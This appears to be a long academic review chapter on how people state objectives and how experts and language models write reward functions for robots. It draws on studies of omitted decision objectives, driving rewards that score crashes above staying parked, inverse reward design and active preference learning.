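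Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response Alternatives*, describe an open survey question as a test of free recall and a list of answers as a test of recognition, which is easier. They add that people leave out things that seem too obvious to mention or that may not be what the interviewer wants. A robot's owner might leave out "don't run anyone over" because it seems too obvious.

All of this assumes that the objective mattered to the person before they saw the list, but they may have adopted it because they saw it there. One item on the internship list was "allows me to meet interesting people", which few students would reject.

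Bond and colleagues checked whether the internship students would rate any objective highly by adding a bogus one to the ratings, about mentoring other employees, which no student had listed. It averaged 2.9, and an objective that only five students had ticked averaged 4.7, so the students did not rate everything highly. However, they would also have rated ticked items above these two if they had adopted the ticked items on the spot.

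Bond and colleagues also considered whether participants had been lazy. Lazy participants should have listed few objectives and ticked many new ones, but the two numbers had a slight positive correlation of 0.18, which was not significant. This doesn't rule out laziness, because some people find more things relevant than others and would both list and tick more. The researchers also argue that anonymous participants had no reason to tick items just to look thorough, although in two of the studies each person received an email about their own answers.

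However, participants matched items generously, which biased the count of omissions downward. One participant counted "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" as the same objective as meeting senior managers.

None of these checks shows how many items people would tick on a different list. Participants ticked about half of the items in all three studies, so a longer list of equally plausible items might have made them look more forgetful. Giving two groups lists of different lengths would test whether list length has this effect.

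Some of the objectives people left out were probably not separate goals either. The internship list included "enhances my resume", "is at a well-recognized/respected company" and "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers". A student who wrote down only job offers might tick the other two as ways of getting those offers. Bond and colleagues did not separate means from ends, because one person's means can be another's end. An engineer has to separate them, because a weighted sum with all three items would count job offers three times.

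### Twelve executives at a technology firm

Keeney had seen a similar gap at Seagate Software. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asking about customers, shareholders, society and their own ambitions, then sent each a written list to correct and extend. The combined list had 39 specific objectives. On average, each executive had named 14 of them (36%), and only one had named more than half.

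The executives were motivated and well informed, and they had more help than the students, but the 36% doesn't measure forgetting in the same way. The group agreed that the combined list described what the company wanted, whereas the students each ticked the objectives that mattered to them personally. Twelve people with different jobs will also produce a longer list together than any of them would alone, even if nobody forgets anything. The case is better evidence that it helps to ask several people than it is of how much one person leaves out.

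### Thinking too narrowly or not deeply enough

People might omit objectives because they consider only some kinds of objective, or because they stop too soon within each kind. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) tried to separate these explanations. They first asked students why they had missed objectives when choosing a poster. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, 49% described thinking too narrowly and 36% described not thinking enough.

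Bond and colleagues then sorted each full list from their earlier data into four categories. In the first business-school study, people had listed an average of 2.60 objectives in their fullest category and 0.58 in their emptiest. Chance would produce nearly the same unevenness, although the researchers took it as strong evidence of narrow thinking. If someone recalls six of 14 relevant objectives at random, and the 14 are spread evenly over four categories, the fullest category will contain about 2.5 on average and the emptiest about 0.6.

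In one experiment, 20 doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic. They then got a page with headings such as "personal objectives while a student" and added an average of 4.5 more, which they rated nearly as important as the first ones (7.3 against 7.7). The headings may not explain all the additions, because the page also gave students a second chance to think. Afterwards, the students ticked about nine further objectives that they had not listed at either stage.

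In a second experiment, 158 new MBA students had only one chance to list their objectives for choosing a school. They did so with no help, with four sample objectives, or under category headings. Students given headings listed an average of 12.7 objectives, against 9.2 for those without help, but both groups later ticked an average of 7.9 objectives that they had missed. The headings seem to have made the lists more specific but not more complete.

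If anything, the sample objectives did harm. Students given the four samples listed about 10.5 objectives after a correction for those four, not significantly more than students without help, and later ticked 10.8 that they had missed. Three of the samples concerned reputation or ranking, which may have kept students thinking about that subject. Some of the extra omissions may also come from students who did not count the printed samples as their own.

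The largest experiment tested whether people could find more objectives if pushed. First, 295 MBA students listed their objectives for an internship, averaging 6.4 each. Some were then asked only to review their list and add anything missing. The rest also read a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, and that the missing ones are just as important.

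| Request after the first list | Objectives added, on average | People who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review, no warning | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning and four category names | 3.56 | 81% |

The warning increased the number of objectives people added fivefold, and higher targets increased it further. Once people had read the warning, category names had little statistically reliable effect. So lack of persistence seems to explain more of the omissions than narrow thinking does. Students who had already chosen an internship listed no more objectives than those still looking, which suggests that making a decision once does not by itself prevent omissions.

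Students rated the added objectives about as highly as their original ones (7.23 against 7.28). Most of them had just been told in the warning that the two kinds were equally important, which weakens the ratings as evidence of quality.

The result also bears on whether people adopt objectives from a list. The warning didn't name any objectives, so the ones people added without category names came from their own memory or reasoning. They added about three, while the earlier internship students ticked nearly eight new ones on a similar list. The additional five or so may have been harder to recall, or the list may have suggested them.

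### Preferences as memory

Weber and Johnson's account of preferences could explain much of this. They propose that people answer questions about their preferences by putting a series of queries to their memory, usually without noticing. Each answer makes related thoughts easier to retrieve (priming) and temporarily blocks competing ones (interference). For example, someone who has just moved may be about to recall their new phone number, then forget it when a clerk reads out the old one.

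The order in which people consider reasons affects their answer. In experiments by Hoch that Weber and Johnson review, people listed reasons for and against buying a product, and they gave more reasons on whichever side they began with. Those who began with reasons for buying were more likely to predict that they would buy it. This difference disappeared when Hoch left time between the reasons and the prediction.

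On this account, an owner who starts with the robot's speed will easily think of late deliveries and slow lifts but not of the fire door. A list helps because people can recognise an item without searching their memory for it, and a warning helps because it prompts them to search again. The account also explains why sample objectives can backfire, since seeing part of a set can make the rest harder to recall. It fits less well with the internship students, who still omitted half their objectives after a week of reflection. Interference fades, so returning to the question several times should have helped them recall more. They might have omitted even more without the week, but the study had no group that went without it.

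How easily a criterion comes to mind can affect how much weight people give it, as well as whether they list it. Mandel and Johnson found that a background of blue sky and clouds made people think of comfort. When they put it on the opening page of an online furniture shop, visitors who saw it were more likely to choose a comfortable, expensive couch over a cheaper one. Mentioning noise to a robot's owner might likewise remind them of a criterion they care about and lead them to give it more weight than they would have the next day.

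Weber and Johnson also suggest that people's memories are poorly organised for thinking about money and time. Most people can quickly say what a can of cola costs, but struggle to name something that costs $400. If the same is true of minutes, the owner may easily picture a robot bumping into somebody but find it hard to think of what a colleague would do with an extra minute. The owner would then give delay too little weight when writing the specification, even if they value their colleagues' time highly.

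### Recovering criteria without comparing routes

An engineer can help the owner notice the missing criterion by showing them a route on which the robot blocks the fire door. People who grade language-model outputs also notice new criteria when they see examples. But Bond and colleagues' warning worked without any options to compare, so an engineer can give the owner the same kind of warning before the robot has driven anywhere.

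Bond and colleagues advise people to list their objectives alone, then try to roughly double the number, and only then look at other people's ideas or a ready-made list. The engineer could tell the owner that most first lists miss about half of what matters, ask for six more items, and then ask about the people in the corridor, the recipients, the building and emergencies in turn. The engineer should also ask why each item matters. If the owner wants the robot to be quiet only so that meetings aren't interrupted, one feature for interruptions may replace several for noise.

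In a field test, a ready-made list helped people more than category names did. Haag, Zürcher and Lienert (2019), in *Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning*, asked 71 people involved in five Swiss wastewater decisions for their objectives. Unaided, they named 3.3 on average. Category names and imagining other people's perspectives did not help much, but a list raised the average to 12. As in the student studies, people may have adopted some of those 12 from the suggestions. Five to nine participants were enough to produce the 30 to 38 distinct objectives in each case, so a building manager could compile a good list from a handful of colleagues.

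A list written by the engineer alone may leave out what its readers care about. In *Wiki surveys*, Salganik describes an experiment by Schuman and Presser in which one group chose what they most wanted in a job from five options and another answered in their own words. Nearly 60% of the free answers fell outside the five options. Salganik and Levy's remedy was a survey in which people choose between pairs of ideas but can also add their own. When New York City used it to collect ideas for a greener city, participants had contributed eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas. The warehouse study's interface did not let people add their own ideas.

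A language model can also suggest objectives. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert compared objectives from GPT-4o Mini, which newer models have since overtaken, with sets published by decision analysts. Most of the model's objectives were reasonable individually, but its sets were repetitive and had gaps. For automated driving, it left out speed and comfort. Simon and Siebert recommend that people brainstorm before they see the model's suggestions, so that the suggestions don't narrow their thinking.

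Talking to a language model may also shift the weights people give their objectives. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 US adults write advice on real dilemmas, either after chatting with a model or after reading a fixed text of AI-generated considerations. The models had instructions to help people reason without recommending anything, and the instructions named no values. People who had chatted still reported priorities that leaned 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations further towards personal interests than those of people who had read the text. The difference had almost vanished by the next task. An engineer who uses a chatbot to find missing criteria should therefore ask people to weight the criteria in a later session.

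Bond and colleagues have no direct evidence that fuller lists lead to better decisions. The benefit is easier to see for a robot, because an engineer who doesn't know about a criterion can't build a feature for it. But prompts can recover only what somebody can recall or recognise, so they are least useful for problems that no one in the building has encountered. A trial run can reveal such problems if the robot runs into them.

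## Reward functions written by experts

A reward function turns a list of what people want from a robot into a formula that gives each item a numerical weight. Some researchers write reward functions routinely, so their formulas are a good test of how well people can state weights in advance. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning, in which a simulated car tries out actions and learns to collect as much reward as possible. Seven of the nine reward functions they could test scored a car that crashes halfway to its destination higher than one that stays parked. The designers almost certainly did not want that. They probably had the right preference and failed to express it in the formula, but that may not explain all the other errors in their reward functions.

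### Checks on published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues studied ten of the 19 papers closely and wrote to their authors for missing details. The main checks require only the reward formula and common sense about driving, so they can be done without training a car.

| Check | Papers checked | Papers with the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards a manner of driving instead of a result | 19 | 13, and arguably 2 more |
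| Scores a crash halfway above staying parked | 9 | 7 |
| Allows more crashes than a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 has | 9 | 9 |
| Authors tuned the formula by trial and error | 8 | 8 |

The second check tests whether the formula ranks two trips in the same order as nearly everyone would. For example, the reward function published with the driving simulator CARLA gives one point per metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. Knox and colleagues estimate that on a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway scores 501 and a parked car scores 0. One of the seven formulas that failed was for a racing video game, where a crash matters much less.

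The first check is for reward shaping, which means adding rewards for behaviour the designer expects to help. Researchers rewarded cars for overtaking, for keeping to the middle of the lane, or for not changing lanes. These rewards are guesses about how to drive well, and they can make the driving worse. For example, penalising lane changes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

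Knox and colleagues also advise designers to look for missing attributes. A car that earns points only for progress may brake and accelerate so hard that its passengers feel ill. The reviewers don't count how many formulas fail this check, but none of the ten they set out in full has a term for fuel or vehicle wear, both of which they list among the things that matter in driving. The MBA students made similar omissions when they listed their objectives.

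### From a crash penalty to a crash rate

Two of the nine formulas did score a parked car above a crashed one. To test these, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point, the crash rate at which a formula gives driving and staying parked the same score. One, which Isele and colleagues published in 2018 for crossing intersections, has three terms. The car loses 0.01 points every fifth of a second, loses 10 points if it collides, and gains 1 point when it reaches the far side. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds and that the time limit is 20 seconds.

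| What the car does | Time penalty | Other points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely in 4 seconds | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Crashes after 2 seconds | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Waits until time runs out | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |

If the car crosses safely with probability p and otherwise crashes, its average score is 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p). Setting this equal to the score for waiting gives

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

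p = 9.1/10.9 = 0.835

The formula favours driving as long as fewer than about one crossing in six ends in a crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the threshold is about one crash every 110 metres.

The other formula that passed the first comparison is the strictest of the nine, and it allows about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash about once every 2,000 kilometres. To match that rate, the intersection formula would need a crash penalty of about 180,000 points instead of 10. The comparison is a little unfair to the intersection formula, because crashes are more common at intersections than on open road, but that cannot account for a gap this large.

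The acceptable crash rate also depends on the time limit, not just on the penalty of 10. When something blocks the car's view, Isele and colleagues allow 60 seconds for the crossing instead of 20. Waiting until time runs out then loses 3 points. If a safe crossing still takes 4 seconds, driving scores better than waiting even when one crossing in three ends in a crash. That is double the acceptable rate under the 20-second limit, with the same weights.

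The designers may have chosen small penalties to keep the car learning. A car that is still learning crashes often, and if it loses 180,000 points for each crash, it may learn that the best policy is never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they recommend starting with a car that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value. If the designers chose 10 points for this reason, the penalty is weak evidence of how bad they think a crash is.

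### Tuning until the car behaves

Researchers behind eight of the papers told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their formulas. All eight had written a weighted sum, trained a car with it, watched the result, and changed the weights or the terms until the car drove acceptably. The published weights therefore reflect revisions made after seeing the car's behaviour, and most of the formulas still rank a crash above staying parked.

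Trial and error probably missed this because the designers judged the trained car and not the formula. A car may learn to avoid collisions because a crash ends the trip, so the car can't earn more points. The designers see a car that drives acceptably and have no reason to check how the formula scores a crash relative to staying at home. Those relative scores matter when somebody uses the same formula to train a different car or to decide whether a car is safe enough to drive.

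Knox and colleagues object to tuning a reward function so that a particular learning system does well, but they think it is legitimate to revise one when watching the car has changed the designer's understanding of good performance. In that case, the first version may have accurately stated what the designer believed at the time. The published papers don't show which revisions were of this kind.

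### Thirty experts with a known goal

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched experts write reward functions for a task with a clear goal. They recruited 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students, and gave each an hour. The task is set on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. A simulated creature can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is for the creature to be hungry on as few of the 200 steps as possible.

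Participants had to choose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and could train as many creatures as they had time for. A correct answer was to give 1 point whenever the creature wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from that reward, yet 97% of participants added rewards or penalties for other things, such as thirst.

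When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the participants' formulas led to the best behaviour, but only 47% did when the food and water were in opposite corners. The other 53% failed to express the task, although the participants knew the goal exactly and had only four numbers to set.

Booth and colleagues also asked participants to think aloud, which helps to explain the failures. In 83% of the sessions, people chose numbers by judging how good it was to be in each state. One participant gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered best, and −1 to being both, which they considered worst. They gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.35 to being thirsty but not hungry.

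The creature adds up its points over time, so these numbers can keep it from ever eating, even though they may look sensible. Suppose the food and water are nine steps apart. On a lucky trip, the creature walks to the food without getting thirsty, eats for ten steps, and walks back thirsty and hungry. It earns about 3.4 points over 29 steps, or 0.12 per step. If it stays at the water and drinks, it earns 0.3 on most steps, and it still averages about 0.17 if it is thirsty a tenth of the time. Only 30% of participants said anything suggesting they had considered how points accumulate.

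Someone can sincerely rate how good each state is and still write a reward function that rewards starvation. Similarly, an office manager could give a delivery robot a small bonus for each second it spends well away from people, then find it parked in an empty corridor instead of making deliveries.

### A weight that depends on the learner

Booth and colleagues also found that people fitted their rewards too closely to one algorithm. Of 22 participants who had tried several formulas and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout, 15 (68%) had already written and rejected a formula that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's rejected formula kept the creature fed for an average of 28 steps per episode during training with one of these algorithms, compared with 0.2 for the formula they submitted.

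The 68% probably overstates the problem. The researchers counted a formula as overfitted if any earlier attempt beat it with any of the three algorithms, so a person who chose the formula that performed best on average could still be counted as overfitting. The required margin was also small, equal to four extra steps without hunger in each 200-step episode.

Their computer experiments support the general point more strongly. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well the creature did while learning, then ranked them again after changing the discount factor, which sets the weight given to later rewards. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. Because the score covered all of training, it partly reflects how quickly the creature learned, not only how it behaved at the end.

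A weight in a reward function expresses how much something matters and also helps a particular algorithm learn. Even people who are certain of their preferences can't tell from them which weight will help the algorithm. Booth and colleagues suggest defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting for the algorithm. An engineer who does this can ask the robot's owner about only the first definition.

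### Treating a written reward as evidence

If experts often write the wrong formula, a robot could treat the formula as a clue to what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who tests a robot on dirt paths and grass. Her formula rewards reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, but she never thinks of lava. If the robot later meets lava and follows her formula literally, it may go straight through.

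Their method assumes that designers tend to write formulas that work well in the situations they had in mind. If w stands for the true weights, w′ for the written ones and M for the environment the designer was thinking of, the probability of writing w′ is

P(w′ given w and M) ∝ exp(β · E[w·φ(ξ)])

Here ξ is a trajectory the robot would take in M if it followed the written weights, φ(ξ) lists that trajectory's features, and E averages over the trajectories it might take. The sum w·φ(ξ) is the value of that trajectory by the designer's true standards. The number β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. If one formula would lead to behaviour worth 5 points to her and another to behaviour worth 3, then with β = 1 she is about seven times (e²) as likely to write the first.

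The robot then infers the true weights from the written formula. The engineer's test area had no lava, so a designer who hates lava and one who doesn't mind it could both have written this formula. The robot therefore remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine this inference with cautious planning, in which the robot picks the route that does best under the worst weights that are still plausible, so it goes round the lava.

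This method directly addresses the problem of a criterion that nobody thought of, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that its caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They tested the method only in simulations, where it greatly reduced how often the robot entered lava, and left studies with people for later.

Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, because many of their experts' formulas worked in some layouts and failed in others. But the results also point to a weakness, because the method assumes that a designer's mistakes are random, and the experts mostly made the same mistake of rating states one at a time. A robot that doesn't account for this habit will misinterpret their formulas in a consistent direction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention systematic errors as a subject for future work.

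### One environment at a time

A designer choosing one set of weights for many environments may fix the robot's behaviour in one and spoil it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) have the designer write a separate reward for each environment, then use an algorithm to infer a common reward from them. In their user study, people designed rewards for a robot navigating a grid, with the environments shown separately in one condition and all at once in the other. The researchers measured how long people took, how easy they found the task and how well the resulting rewards performed. They applied the same kind of inference to the rewards from both conditions, which makes it easier to attribute any difference to how people designed them.

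Separate rewards could also show that a person's preferences depend on the environment. Suppose an office manager's formula for a crowded corridor makes a metre of distance worth twelve seconds, and her formula for an empty one makes it worth five. She may have chosen the second number carelessly, since almost any weight produces the same route in an empty corridor. Or she may want more distance in a crowd, in which case the common formula needs a feature for crowding. If the inference instead treats both formulas as imperfect reports of a single set of weights, it will produce a compromise that she doesn't want in either corridor.

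In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the system proposes new environments that are likely to expose a flaw in the current reward function. The designer looks at what the robot would do there and revises the function. Some of the useful environments did not look difficult. In one, an automated car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. Across six starting environments, the proposed environments led to better reward functions than random ones or ones that a rule of thumb rated as hard.

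However, these results come from a simulated designer whose true weights were fixed in advance. This is a reasonable way to test whether the system finds flaws, but it can't show what happens when a real designer sees the crash and starts to care more about collisions. The revised formula would be better by that person's new standards, and the system would record the change as the correction of an error.

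### Checking a formula against a ranking

People may find it easier to rank a few trajectories than to write a reward function, and a designer can check a reward function against such a ranking. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) propose a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If there are no ties, the score is the number of ranked pairs on which the reward function agrees with the person, minus the number on which it disagrees, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

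In their example, a car can drive safely (10 points), stay parked (0 points), crash (−50 points), or take a gamble with a 90% chance of driving safely and a 10% chance of crashing. The gamble is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average, so the formula ranks it above staying parked, although a person would probably rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

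The score looks fairly good even though the one disagreement is about whether to accept a 10% risk of crashing. It would also be 0.67 if the disagreement were instead a harmless one about two safe trips next to each other in the ranking. The coefficient counts all disagreements equally, so a designer should look at the pairs behind it. The ranking also leaves a wide range of possible weights for crashing. With these rewards, any crash penalty above 90 points, whether 100 or 100,000, would put the gamble below staying parked.

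In their user study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for the hungry creature's task, aiming to match an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. They picked the function that trained the better creature 65% of the time when they had only the formulas and the ranking, and 93% of the time with the coefficient. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own score rather than from a person, so the preferences they were trying to match were perfectly consistent.

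*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) used the judgements of a real expert, though the expert was one of its authors. Another 11 practitioners set eight weights in a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft on a pad. They watched 15 pairs of clips, learned which landing the expert preferred in each pair, and adjusted the weights as often as they liked. All 11 could see how their reward function scored each clip, and six also saw the coefficient.

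Spacecraft trained on the final formulas landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the designer had seen the coefficient and in 20% when the designer had not. The difference was just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042). The 20% average is misleading because, with five people and a standard error of 0.20, one person's formula must have worked nearly every time and the other four almost never. One more formula that worked as reliably would have doubled the group's average.

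These practitioners had the features, a description of the task, and 15 examples of what the expert wanted. Those without the coefficient changed their weights about 50 times on average, but four of the five still ended up with a formula that hardly ever worked. The task was also laborious for those who saw the coefficient, who made about 44 changes.

Muslimani and colleagues therefore also have a computer learn the reward directly from comparisons by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient. They prove that, in the limit, mistaken answers leave the best reward unchanged as long as each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The proof assumes that every comparison has a right answer, so it doesn't cover someone who has no preference between two landings until asked.

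### Language models that write and revise rewards

Language models can now take over the trial and error. A model reads a description of the task, writes several reward functions as computer code, and revises them based on how robots trained on each one behave. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods of this kind on simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing the reward functions. In one round for a button-pressing task, the model wrote eight reward functions from the same description. Robots trained on the best one succeeded in 89% of attempts, while those trained on the worst never succeeded.

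Further rounds improved the robots' behaviour on some tasks but didn't generally bring the formulas closer to the ones the benchmark's designers had written. How closely a formula matched the designers' version was also almost unrelated to how well the robot did, with rank correlations of −0.08 and 0.08 on two sets of tasks. As in the warehouse study, a system can find good behaviour without identifying anyone's weights.

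The designers' own reward functions also had flaws. They specified what the robot should achieve but left out most of how it should do it. On two tasks where a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained robots earned at least three quarters of the available reward, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then programmed robots to hop backwards or rock in place, and these earned about as much. In another task, a robot scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

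Two raters checked the scores by watching recordings and judging whether the robot completed the task and whether it did so in the way they expected, which the study calls naturalness. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness. Both raters had co-written the study, so they had probably discussed these tasks and may have agreed more than two strangers would.

The raters could have had firm preferences about how a robot should move and still produced the lower figure, because each compared the robot with their own expectations, which can differ from person to person. Their confidence varied with the type of robot. For the humanoid robots, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were zero, and the raters were highly confident in all 73. They were highly confident in 60% of their ratings for robot arms handling objects and in only 47% for robots assisting patients. People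 seem to recognise grotesque movement at once but to be much less sure about ordinary movement between clumsy and graceful. Asking the same raters again a month later would help to show whether their less confident ratings reflected settled tastes.

Many of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study made mistakes in code or arithmetic. Language models can do both tasks, but someone still has to tell the models what counts as good behaviour or judge the results.

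### Having a preference and writing it down

Much of this evidence is consistent with experts having stable preferences but being bad at translating them into numbers. Booth and colleagues gave their participants the goal, and both studies of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient supplied someone else's ranking, so participants could fail only at translation. The researchers who designed the reward functions in the driving papers surely preferred a parked car to a crashed one, and Knox and colleagues could assume this without asking them.

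For the same reason, these studies can't show that experts have preferences precise enough to translate into a reward function. Preferring a parked car to a crash only ranks two extreme outcomes. To set the penalty for crashing, the designer also needs to know what risk of a crash is acceptable for a trip, and it is much less obvious that anyone has such a figure in mind. Knox and colleagues can only estimate a rough range for it, based on American law, which forbids drunk driving but allows 16-year-olds to drive.

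Their own attempt to write one part of a driving reward shows how a preference can emerge from a comparison. They first scored progress as the share of the route the car completes, which seemed reasonable. Then they compared a taxi that always stops exactly halfway with one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both complete half the route on average and so get the same score, but the authors would much rather use the one that cancels. They may have had this preference all along without noticing that their formula contradicted it. Their replacement was less definite. They suspect that being dropped far from both home and destination is usually worst, and that the value of any other stopping point depends on why the passenger was travelling.

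This suggests asking experts for different things in advance. They can say which of two very different outcomes is worse, and a designer can check any formula against those answers before training a robot. They can also state an acceptable crash rate and let a computer find the penalty. In the intersection example, they would name a limit of one crash per 2,000 kilometres, or a far stricter one, instead of guessing a penalty of 180,000 points. Some institutions have already set such figures. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $11.6 million in 2020, and Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term of a driving reward in money in a similar way.

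That would remove the errors of translation, but it would still require a way to set the amounts. Knox and colleagues propose using what people are willing to pay. As the gambling experiments showed, though, the price people put on a smoother ride may not predict which ride they would choose.

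## Assistive robots that let users explore before they answer

People can often say which of two routes they prefer even when they cannot quantify how much an extra metre of distance matters to them. Active preference learning relies on this. The warehouse system turned such choices into weights by ruling out every weight that conflicted with an answer. Many other methods give each possible set of weights a probability and update the probabilities after every answer.

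The person still has to be able to judge the options from the first question. Someone who has never used an assistive robot may not know what it can do or how they would like it to hand them a cup. Researchers have responded by making the questions easier, letting people browse the robot's behaviours, and telling them what each question is about.

### One answer and three possible weights

Suppose the owner of an office robot would accept a delay of 4, 8 or 12 seconds for each extra metre between the robot and other people, and the robot initially gives each rate a probability of one third. It offers a direct route and a detour that keeps it one metre further from people but takes 8 seconds longer. In the usual noisy-choice model, with each second worth half a point of score, the owner picks the detour with a probability of 12% if their rate is 4 seconds, 50% if it is 8 and 88% if it is 12.

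The owner picks the detour. Bayes' rule multiplies each rate's old probability by the probability of this answer under that rate, then rescales the results to add up to one. The three rates now have probabilities of 8%, 33% and 59%. The middle rate's probability has not changed, because both answers were equally likely under that rate.

To choose a question, the robot calculates how much it can expect to learn from the answer:

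information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the weights)

H is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit and an outcome that is certain has 0. The first term is large when the robot cannot predict the answer. The second is large when the owner would waver even with fixed weights, so subtracting it penalises questions that are hard to answer.

| What the detour adds | Chosen if rate is 4 | Chosen if rate is 8 | Chosen if rate is 12 | Information gain |
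|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre, 8 seconds | 12% | 50% | 88% | 0.32 bits |
| 3 metres, 24 seconds | 0.2% | 50% | 99.8% | 0.65 bits |
| 3 metres, 18 seconds | 5% | 95% | over 99.9% | 0.73 bits |

If every available detour adds one metre, the 8-second question is the most informative one the robot can ask. But an owner whose rate is 8 seconds finds the two routes equal and can only guess. The question is still worth asking because it distinguishes an owner whose rate is 4 seconds from one whose rate is 12, and the robot cannot know in advance that the owner's rate is 8. Wider detours avoid this problem. With three extra metres, the 18-second question is the most informative of the three in the table, and an owner with a rate of 4, 8 or 12 seconds would find it easy to answer.

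### Questions that people can answer

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, give the example of an automated car that has to learn what speed, between 20 and 30 mph, its owner prefers for merging. Halving that range means asking whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph, which nobody can tell apart. An older method, volume removal, tends to produce such questions because its only criterion is that the robot cannot predict the answer. Bıyık and colleagues prove that no question scores higher under this method than showing the same trajectory twice, a question that scores zero under information gain.

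They compared the two methods with 15 people in simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 people watching a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half from each method, in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the final behaviour those questions led to.

However, the researchers had first asked everyone to rank the features, to encourage consistent answers. Anyone without settled priorities had to decide on them then. The study therefore shows that the questions were easy for people who had just ranked the features, which is a more favourable case than a new user's first session.

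In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues also tried an "about equal" button, which reduced the number of wrong answers. They left it out of these user studies. With real people the button would be ambiguous, because someone who had no exchange rate at all might also press it. The algorithm would then treat the two routes as worth nearly the same to that person.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) changes the surroundings as well as the routes. For a delivery robot, the algorithm might turn grass into gravel on an imagined map so that two candidate sets of weights lead to clearly different routes. In a study with 25 people, its median rating for ease of choosing was 6 out of 7, compared with 5 and 4.5 for two other methods. After six questions, the median correlation between the learned reward and the "true" one was 0.97 in a tabletop task and 0.78 in a delivery task.

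The researchers chose that true reward themselves. They had told participants to keep the robot arm away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt roads, and they suggest that a few poor results came from people who did not follow the instructions. Answers that reflected a participant's own preferences instead would therefore have counted as errors. Once the penalty for path length is included, the researchers' weights also made a metre of asphalt twice as bad as a metre of grass, but from the instructions, as Tung and colleagues describe them, participants learned only that grass might be less energy-efficient. Participants had to decide for themselves how to weigh asphalt against grass, which may partly explain the lower correlation in the delivery task.

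### Browsing before deciding

Researchers who study computer interfaces distinguish information retrieval, in which people know what they are looking for, from exploratory search, in which they learn what is available and what they want as they go. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* applies exploratory search to robots. It draws on sessions in which 25 people designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helped them find things in a room. They needed one signal each for when the robot was ready, when it was searching, when it had the item in its backpack, and when it had found something it couldn't carry. Each signal combined a video, a sound and a head movement, chosen from more than 5,000 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 movements.

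*The RoSiD Tool* (Dennler, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface that let people answer questions by choosing one of three options or rejecting all three. They could also browse up to a hundred options at a time, filter them by keyword and play promising ones on the robot. With no time limit, people spent an average of 654 seconds browsing and 415 seconds answering questions. On average, they played about 73 behaviours but answered only about 15 questions. They gave the tool a median usability score of 75 out of 100.

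People took longest to design the first signal and about equally long on each of the other three. Dennler and colleagues conclude that people were learning to use the tool. They might instead have spent the extra time finding out what the robot could do, or settling on a style they then reused, and the timings cannot distinguish between these explanations. The tool also ordered search results using people's answers, so browsing was not fully independent of the questions. For example, someone who picked a barking sound early on might then have found similar sounds near the top of the list.

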